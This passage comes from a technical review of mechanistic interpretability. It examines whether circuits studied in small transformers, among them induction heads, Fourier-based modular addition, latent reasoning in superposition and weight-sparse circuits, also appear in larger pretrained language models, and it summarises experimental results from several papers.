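2. At the second "Durs", the induction head in the second layer compares the current token with the recorded predecessor at every earlier position. The best match is the position of "leys", so the head attends there.
3. The head's value and output matrices copy the token it attends to, which raises the score of "leys".

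A one-layer model can't do this, because the keys must contain information that only an earlier head could have added. The rule also works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

In these small models, researchers could read the mechanism from the weights. Multiplying the matrices along the copying path gives a table of how much attending to each token raises the score of each possible next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report that in every induction head they had studied this way, the table has mostly positive eigenvalues, a sign that tokens tend to raise their own scores. The matrices that control attention have a similar property, which makes the head attend to positions whose recorded previous token matches the current token.

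Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, knew of no work on the configurational axis for induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this axis in two-layer transformers. It describes a simple structure in the weight matrices that implement the head. For a minimal task and a modified architecture, it proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and its experiments show that only three of those dimensions account for the head's formation. Researchers could not check a large model for the same structure so directly, because its weights also serve many other purposes.

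### Induction heads in larger models

Models with MLP blocks are much harder to read from their weights, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They give the model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and its output raises that token's score. Many later papers measure only the attention. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) acknowledges that this attention measure is a proxy and that identifying a true induction head requires a mechanistic check.

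The behaviour can have more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different one in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, not its identity, to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. Both mechanisms predict "leys" after "Durs", but their heads interact differently. Whether the two-layer circuit recurs in GPT-2 therefore depends on whether circuits are compared by their function or by how their heads interact.

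Olsson and colleagues also made a more ambitious claim, that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, because it has more text to draw on. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. (They wrote the subtraction the other way round, which only changes the sign.)

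They followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short period, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads and showed little of this increase.

To go beyond this correlation, they changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

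k′ⱼ = a·kⱼ + (1 − a)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head had its own value of a, between 0 and 1, learned during training. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time, but this was done only in small models.

| Evidence | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
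|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with only about 15 points in training to compare |
| The changed architecture shifts both | Yes | Yes | Smaller effect |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Yes, almost all of it | Yes, though MLP blocks make the share hard to judge | Not tested |

For large models, then, the claim rested mainly on timing and analogy with small models. Olsson and colleagues pointed out a serious alternative. A model may learn to combine heads from different layers at about this time, and induction heads could be just one of several mechanisms this makes possible. A larger model has room for more of these mechanisms.

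They also looked at induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met the behavioural definition attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. These heads match similar things as well as identical tokens, so they would be useful for more than copying. But they are a few chosen examples, and nobody removed them to measure the effect on the model.

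### Later tests of what the heads contribute

In-context learning more commonly means picking up a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should continue with "Cairo". An induction head can't copy "Cairo", because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples show. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts whose examples had correct answers. They shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the average output and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

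Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each attention head on two functions: induction and carrying task information, which is the role of function-vector heads. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both, but the two scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads may also remove heads that carry task information. To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa.

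In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially, and the gap between the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types had similar effects. But induction heads affected the loss measure more than function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, although this difference shrank with size. Induction heads recur across the whole range, but someone who studied only the smallest model would overestimate their importance for few-shot learning in the larger ones.

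Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes it easier to learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that did little to encourage copying. When a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they left its second token out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

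| Test | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 few-shot tasks, at the end of training | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with no example sharing the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the same number of tokens at random left copying almost unchanged, at 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the loss of copying. The last row matters because some tasks have few possible answers, and a model can score well on them by repeating an answer from the examples. Without that shortcut, the model trained to copy less did better. It also began to learn the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, without the sudden change in training that Olsson and colleagues observed.

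This weakens the argument from timing, since few-shot learning can develop even when most of the copying doesn't. The altered model still formed some weak induction heads, so the experiment can't show that few-shot learning needs none. The main results also come from one training run per condition, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

The number of induction heads depends on whether a model has another way to copy. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a separate built-in component for copying. They copied better than ordinary models, but the rest of the network formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

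How a model acquires its depth also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to every token. An ordinary model with 3 billion parameters had all its layers from the start. A grown model began with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated some of them during training. A looped model ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, as in Yin and Steinhardt's results, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the loss measure. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

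Kapl and colleagues traced the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads back to four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of those four were already strong before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descend from those two. In this case, a circuit from a small transformer recurs in a larger one because the researchers copied it there. In the ordinary model, each induction head formed separately.

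### Modular addition and ordinary addition

Arithmetic is a less clear case. The small transformer that learned modular addition with a Fourier transform in effect turned numbers into angles. For example, on a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. These angles add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 on the clock.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. It can get those of a sum by multiplying the originals, since

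cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar rule holds for the sine. With p as the number of hours, each possible answer c then gets a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Here k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. With k = 1 and 12 hours, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.87, so a small error could change the result. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 5 gives the right answer 2 and every wrong answer at most 1. The trained network likewise combines several values of k.

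Pretrained models have a different task, because ordinary sums don't wrap around and the model has to handle numbers of many lengths alongside everything else it has learned. Researchers disagree about how these models add. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models rely on a collection of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that they use trigonometry.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of 36 + 59. Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study addition and other behaviours in the same model. According to a review of the paper by the blogger ht0324, one latent is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. This latent resembles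 an entry in a memorised table more than a calculation with angles.

Finding the last digit of a sum is modular addition with p = 10, so the large model solves the small network's task as part of its own. The evidence that it uses a lookup table doesn't rule out that it adds angles. A transcoder might split a calculation with angles into separate cases, just as the small SAEs of Engels and colleagues split a circle among several latents. Interventions could help distinguish the two accounts. If the model adds angles, rotating the representation of one number by a single step should change the last digit by one, whatever the other number is. If it uses a table, removing one latent should mainly affect sums with the pair of final digits that the latent represents.

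Mistral 7B partly matches the small network. Working out "two days from Monday" is addition modulo 7, and Engels and colleagues could change the model's answer by moving its representation of the starting day to another position on a circle of weekdays. The experiment shows that Mistral uses a circular representation of the day, but not that it combines two angles with the formula above.

A pretrained model may also have no single circuit for addition. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each number. For each type, Sun ranked about 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B by how much they mattered, then compared the rankings across types. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the cutoff for similarity, the types fell into about five groups, which depended on which number was longer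 and by how much.

For some pairs of lengths, Gemma's accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first. A model with one general method should do equally well in either order, so this supports the idea that Gemma handles the two orders differently. The number of groups is less certain because it depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.4 puts all 64 types in one group, and stricter cutoffs eventually give each type its own. Rankings of edges also can't show whether the model uses angles, a table or something else within each group. Anyone who looks for the modular-addition circuit in such a model therefore has to specify which sums the circuit should explain.

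### Size and attention design

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied standard circuit methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Venkatesh reports in *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) that the methods still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. Trott reports that the circuits developed similarly in models of different sizes.

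Venkatesh asked whether circuits become more spread out as models grow, and compared two model families with different attention designs. Each attention head in Pythia has its own query, key and value matrices, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The largest Qwen model in the study has 28 sets of queries in each layer but only 4 sets of keys and values.

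For each model, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% of the possible damage on a task:

| Model | Mary task | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

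(The facts are ones that all the models in a family know. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives 1 removal in one place and 8 in another.)

Model family predicts these counts better than model size does. Within Pythia, the counts don't rise steadily with size on two of the three tasks, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters needs fewer removals than a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. A larger model's circuit can therefore depend on fewer heads.

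It is less clear that the attention design is the cause, because the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen disrupts six or seven heads at once. A fairer test would be to remove groups of the same number of heads in Pythia, or to train two models that differ only in attention design.

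A low count also doesn't mean researchers have found the mechanism for a task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both the Mary task and factual recall was in the first layer. A head there has no earlier attention layer before it, so it couldn't directly use a signal that "John" is a repeat, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. It may instead supply something the model needs for almost any text, like the components that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for every task. Venkatesh removed heads from other layers as a control, but testing this possibility would require removing the first-layer head and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks.

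Different tests can give different answers about whether a model has an induction circuit. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M, since removing 20 heads made no meaningful difference to its predictions on repeated tokens. But *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives this model the highest attention-based induction score of eight small models, 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The high-scoring head may attend to the right token without having much effect on the output. Or Venkatesh's prompts may not have suited the model. Even before any heads were removed, its loss on them was 7.7 nats worse than random guessing, so it was confidently predicting wrong tokens and there was little correct behaviour for the removal to damage.

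### Holding several reasoning paths at once

Some mechanisms found in small transformers seem to be absent from pretrained models. One example comes from research on latent reasoning. Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps as text, which commits them to a particular word at each step. A method called Coconut instead feeds the model's last activation vector back in as its next input. In principle, this vector could represent several possible next steps at once.

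*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) calls this "reasoning in superposition". Superposition here means that one vector encodes several candidate continuations, not that more features are stored than there are dimensions.

They used puzzles with made-up words. In one example, Rex is a dax, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The model has to find a chain from "dax" to "blicket", and at first it can't tell whether to go through "wug" or "zug". They compared pretrained models that they had fine-tuned to reason with vectors and small transformers that learned the method from scratch. They then took away the intermediate vectors:

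| Model | Accuracy with the vectors | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models didn't need the vectors. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted the vectors into scores for the words in the puzzle, the final answer already dominated at the first step. The models had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and kept it through the later steps. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the early vectors gave high scores to both the correct next word and the wrong alternatives, as one would expect if the model were tracking several paths at once.

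Size alone can't explain the difference, because the 12-layer model trained from scratch has the same depth and width as GPT-2. Pretraining is a plausible cause. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia 1B an equal mixture of several words as input, its last layers settled on a narrow range of predictions. The same network with random weights didn't do this, and the effect grew gradually during pretraining.

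The two groups differed in more than pretraining. The models trained from scratch solved a simpler version of the puzzle, with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens, and learned under a modified version of Coconut. That version trained them to output the first word in the chain after one vector, the second after two, and so on. The number of vectors could therefore indicate which word to output, and removing all of them may have caused some errors just by removing that cue. The scores for the alternative words are better evidence that these models represented several possible paths at once.

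Width mattered too. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0% with the vectors and 30.9% without them. Another with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72.4% and 70.0%, so it hardly used the vectors. The mechanism doesn't always develop, even among small models trained on the same task.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train small models whose circuits are easy to read, then ask whether ordinary models work the same way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

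They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. Each node was a very small unit, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and every nonzero weight between nodes counted as an edge. At equal task performance, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

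The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP block is active for either kind of opening mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

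A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the model should sometimes close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the complete sparse model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they also take some kind of average. This evidence is indirect, since other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

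Finding small circuits for selected tasks doesn't show that the whole model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled individual weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover little.

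On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse Python model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Those two models differ in many ways, including their training data. In a closer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short, reliable rule.

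Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ones. The method's value for large models therefore depends on whether sparse and dense models share mechanisms.

### Bridges to a dense model

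Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to work alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP block, they added a bridge, a pair of small maps that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back again. They trained the converted activations to match the real ones. They also trained mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

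They tested the result on a dense model with four layers:

1. They found the sparse model's circuit for a task and picked a node that seemed to represent something relevant, such as the type of quotation mark.
2. They gave the model a string that began with a double mark, and changed the node to the value it would have after a single mark.
3. They used the bridge to convert this change into a change in the dense model's activations.
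4. They measured the effect on the dense model's output.

The probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In a second test, the researchers changed a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, as lines starting with "while" do. After "return True", where no colon belongs, the dense model became more likely to add one, though the effect was weaker.

Both results show that a readable node in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that affects the dense model's behaviour in the expected way. Training didn't guarantee this, because it required the activations to match as a whole but didn't specify what effect changing a single node should have. However, Gao and colleagues chose both nodes by hand, describe the work as preliminary, and used a dense model with far fewer layers than GPT-2 small.

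Neither test covers the edges of a circuit. The dense model might represent the type of quotation mark along the direction the bridge found, but use different steps to compute it and carry it to the end of the string. Part of the similarity also comes from the method, since the sparse model was trained to imitate this particular dense model. The circuits of a sparse model trained on its own might differ from the dense model's, even where the bridged model's circuits match. Researchers could test the steps by using the bridges to change the signal that marks where the string opens, then checking whether the dense model's attention moves as the sparse circuit predicts.
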